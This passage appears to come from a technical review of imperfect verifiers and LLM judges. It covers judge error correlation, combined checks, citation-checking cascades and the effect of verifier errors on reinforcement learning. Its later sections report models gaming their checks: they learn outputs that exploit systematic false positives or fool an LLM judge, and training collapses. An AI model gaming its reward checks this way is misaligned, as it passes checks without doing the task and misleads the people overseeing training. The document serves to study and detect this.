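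How strict a check should be also depends on how many attempts are available. Iyengar studied an agent on SWE-bench Verified, using scores that a language model had given its patches. With one attempt per issue, discarding patches that scored below 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the discarded patches were correct and nothing replaced them. Iyengar also fitted a planning method to a small labelled sample. It used no check for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

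Another option is to submit the answer with the highest score instead of any answer that passes. On MATH-500, this raised the share of correct answers from about 81% with LLM judges to between 86% and 93%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the share was only about 43%, lower than with a single call to a judge. Testing the methods on a labelled sample can show which one suits a task.

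### Requiring two checks

A developer might reduce false positives by accepting an output only if it passes two checks. Suppose the checks have false positive rates of 0.2 and 0.3, and each rejects 10% of correct outputs. If their errors are independent, a wrong output that passes one check is as likely as any other wrong output to pass the second, so 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of wrong outputs pass both. If their errors on correct outputs are also independent, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of correct outputs pass both, and the combined false negative rate is 0.19.

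At the other extreme, the second check accepts every wrong output that the first accepts, so the combined FPR is 0.2, the same as for the first check alone.

| Rule for accepting | Errors | FPR | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks accept | Independent | 6% | 19% |
| Both checks accept | Coincide as far as possible | 20% | 10% |
| Either check accepts | Independent | 44% | 1% |
| Either check accepts | Coincide as far as possible | 30% | 10% |

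Adding a second check can make the accepted outputs less reliable. If 500 of 1,000 outputs are correct, the first check accepts 450 correct and 100 wrong ones, so 18.2% of what it accepts is wrong. If the second check accepts the same 100 wrong outputs but rejects 45 of the 450 correct ones, 405 correct and 100 wrong outputs pass both checks, and the wrong share rises to 19.8%.

Each check's error rate isn't enough to distinguish these cases. A developer has to run both checks on the same labelled outputs and count the wrong ones that pass both.

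### Nine judges with two effective votes

The errors of LLM judges overlap heavily. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The ground truth was the majority label of 100 human annotators.

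For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 1 if they err on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The average was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes, with *k* for the number of judges and *r* for the average correlation:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

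Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When the judges agreed unanimously, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets and a set of preference pairs, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. (Finding the best judge requires labelled data.)

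Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, and removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Kohli also tried giving more weight to more accurate judges and estimating each judge's error pattern. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved.

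Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of these "errors" are defensible minority readings. Ambiguity can't be the main explanation, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. But the figure of two votes may depend on the task. Kohli's judges always chose a label or the better of two responses, and their errors might overlap more or less in open-ended grading.

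Iyengar found that the benefit of combining judges' votes depended heavily on the task. On MATH-500, at least six of eight LLM judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, so the extra calls didn't help. On GPQA, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. With 64 attempts per question, it raised the share of correct submissions by 4.8 percentage points.

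A majority vote reinforces the verdict that most judges already give. It rejects a wrong answer that only two of eight judges accept, but if six accept it, the vote is more likely to accept it than a single judge picked at random. Adding votes makes accepted answers more reliable only if it lowers the acceptance rate for wrong answers relative to the rate for correct ones.

### Running cheap exact checks first

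If an output must pass both an exact check and a model-based grader, the order affects how much computation is needed but not which outputs pass. In the argument-graph study, the rule program was thousands of times faster than the model. If the rules reject 300 of 1,000 outputs, running them first avoids 300 calls to the model. An exact check on a property that every correct output must have, such as a valid link, adds no false negatives. Its errors are unlikely to coincide with a language model's, since its result doesn't depend on how plausible the output seems.

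When a check often gets one kind of verdict wrong, a second check should review those verdicts. Rule-based answer checkers in mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a correct one. According to Gupta and Joshi, the *TinyV* project therefore sends only the rejected answers to a small model for review. This improved the trained models by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer.

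*HALLMARK*, a benchmark of real and fake citations, shows that carelessly combining a model with a lookup tool can make it reject more real citations. GPT-5.1 on its own accepted 16.3% of fake citations and rejected 41.1% of real ones. With access to three searchable databases of papers, it accepted only 3.3% of the fakes but rejected 47.8% of the real citations. A lookup tool raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rejection of real citations from about 13% to 43%. (*HALLMARK* uses "false positive" for a real citation that a checker flags, so its terms are translated here.)

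The models tended to reject a citation as soon as one search found no match, even though each database is incomplete. If three databases each independently lacked a random 10% of real papers, requiring a match in all three would reject 27% of real citations, while requiring a match in at least one would reject 0.1%.

The best results came from running a rule-based program that marks each citation as verified, fake or uncertain, then sending only the uncertain ones to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, the system accepted 1.0% of fake citations and rejected 3.7% of real ones. These error rates are a best case, because the same researchers developed the program and the benchmark together.

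The rule program's definite verdicts were more useful when the model couldn't overrule them. With GPT-5.1 as the second stage, the system accepted 2.6% of fakes. When GPT-5.1 instead saw the program's output for every citation and made the final decision, it accepted 15.7% of the fakes it ruled on.

### Random errors in training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several responses to each problem and a check gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Nobody reads the responses, so the model learns to produce whatever the check rewards.

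Gupta and Joshi set out what happens if the errors are random, meaning that a response's content doesn't affect whether the check misjudges it. A correct response gets an average reward equal to the TPR, and a wrong one gets an average reward equal to the FPR. Only the difference between them teaches the model anything, and that difference is Youden's J. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, the learning signal is 70% as strong as with a perfect check. At J = 0 there is nothing to learn, and below 0 the model learns to give wrong answers. (Many training programs also divide the rewards by their spread, which adds another factor.)

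Models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment in the review, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2. A Qwen model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. With half flipped, it learned nothing. But a Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Slower learning can also leave a model permanently worse if training stops after a fixed number of steps.

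False positives and false negatives can do different amounts of damage at the same J, depending on how training uses the verdicts. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, began with a method that trains a model on its own accepted outputs. In training sets of 944 programs, replacing a quarter of the correct programs with wrong ones lowered the model's score on new problems by 1.58 points. Withholding three quarters of the correct programs available for selection made no measurable difference, because enough remained to fill the set.

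In a related experiment, the benefit of training was almost exactly proportional to the share of correct programs. The model gained 7.39 points when all of them were correct and 3.59 when half were. Sampling four times as many programs to choose from added 1.62 points when the chosen programs had to pass every test, and nothing measurable when they passed at least half but not all.

In reinforcement learning, a correct response that the check rejects gets a reward of 0 instead of just being left out, so the model learns to avoid it. When Zhou and colleagues switched to reinforcement learning and made the check reject a quarter of correct programs, 60.8% of the model's own outputs during training were correct, compared with 69.6% with a perfect check. At the same J, false negatives also seemed to hurt performance on new problems more than false positives did, but the difference could be due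 to chance. Gupta and Joshi found the opposite in another programming experiment, with scores of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, so it isn't settled which error is worse in reinforcement learning.

### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Many errors are systematic, meaning they depend on some property of the response. Suppose a check wrongly accepts any response with a certain property, and 1% of the model's responses have it. On a hard problem, such a response may be the only one in its group to earn a reward. Training then makes the property more common, so more of these responses earn rewards in the next round. The FPR can start at 1% and end near 100%. Random errors don't grow like this, because no behaviour would make the check misjudge more responses.

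Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors to a perfect check for arithmetic problems. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly slowed learning. If the check rejected correct answers in one form, the model learned to use another. Systematic false positives did lasting damage. In one case, the false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps, after which almost every response earned the same reward and learning stalled. In others, the model's real accuracy fell to nearly zero.

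The initial error rate didn't predict the outcome. One error pattern caused a collapse, while a related pattern with a higher error rate only made accuracy level off. Gupta and Joshi attribute the outcome to how often the model already produces the property that triggers the error, and how much more reward responses with that property earn. When the property triggered the error only half the time, the extra reward was too small for the model to learn to exploit it. The kind of behaviour rewarded also matters, because accuracy levels off if the model can adopt it and still solve the problem, but collapses if the two conflict.

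### Leaky tests and gullible judges

Training with real, imperfect checks has had both mild and severe effects. Zhang trained two copies of a small Qwen model on the same 250 MBPP tasks, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the much larger EvalPlus set. The weaker original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new tasks, the copy trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

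The weak tests' errors are systematic, but they gave the model no general trick to learn. The wrong programs mostly contained ordinary mistakes that differed from task to task and that the model already made before training. These programs' share of the rewards didn't grow. The results come from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and fairly short training, so a stronger model might still learn to exploit the tests.

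LLM judges have failed much more severely. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts on mathematics answers. Five of ten training runs collapsed, most within about 170 steps, as the model settled on worthless outputs that the judge accepted. In another experiment, 94% of a model's outputs eventually followed one such pattern.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is only a rough guide to the risk of training a model against it. In one comparison, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges at least 92% accurate improved it. But other judges did well in tests beforehand and failed once a model started training against them. Additional training on known weaknesses made one judge much harder to fool during a model's training, but a new search still found outputs that fooled it.

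### Whether an imperfect check is good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye concluded in 2026 that an imperfect verifier is good enough for training, but Zhu and Kang called noisy data destructive that same year. Gupta and Joshi argue that the two groups studied different kinds of error.

Plesner and colleagues mainly used random flips, which they redrew during training. When the flips applied to whole groups of responses, an error rate of up to 15% lowered the best result by less than 2 points. Much of the damage averages out because a flip that rewards a mistake in one round may penalise it in the next. Zhu and Kang replaced correct entries in the answer key with wrong answers that the model tended to give, so the check rewarded the model's most likely mistakes every time. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the entries were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

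The type of error explains most of the disagreement, but the first conclusion may still not hold in general. Plesner and colleagues found that random flips in 10% of individual responses, instead of whole groups, lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. When they used language models as the check, training levelled off at a reward of 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. Neither team studied the errors behind the collapses, which a model can learn to cause in more and more of its responses.

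The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Some Qwen models improve on older benchmarks even when trained with random rewards, possibly because their earlier training data included the problems.

### Measuring errors on the current model's outputs

A check's error rates depend on which model produced the outputs, and they change as that model improves. For example, the tests that accepted 1.5% of one model's wrong programs accepted 31% of another's. Graders without an answer key also miss a larger share of stronger models' errors. Error rates can also change gradually during training. Gupta and Joshi report that as a model trained against a weak judge with medical rubrics, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%.

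Adjusting the threshold can help if the check gives scores. Iyengar used 19 reward models to compare two Llama models' answers. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the stronger model's wrong answers than of the weaker model's. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did, which is what chance would produce. Fixed tests have no threshold to adjust, so developers have to strengthen the tests themselves.

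Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the FPR and the false negative rate separately on the model's own outputs, at the start and end of training. This takes more labelling as the model improves. If 95% of its outputs are correct, someone has to label about 2,000 of them to find 100 wrong ones. Labelling a sample of accepted outputs at regular intervals takes less work and directly measures the share that are wrong. If the reward keeps rising while that share grows, the model may be learning to pass the check instead of solving the problems.
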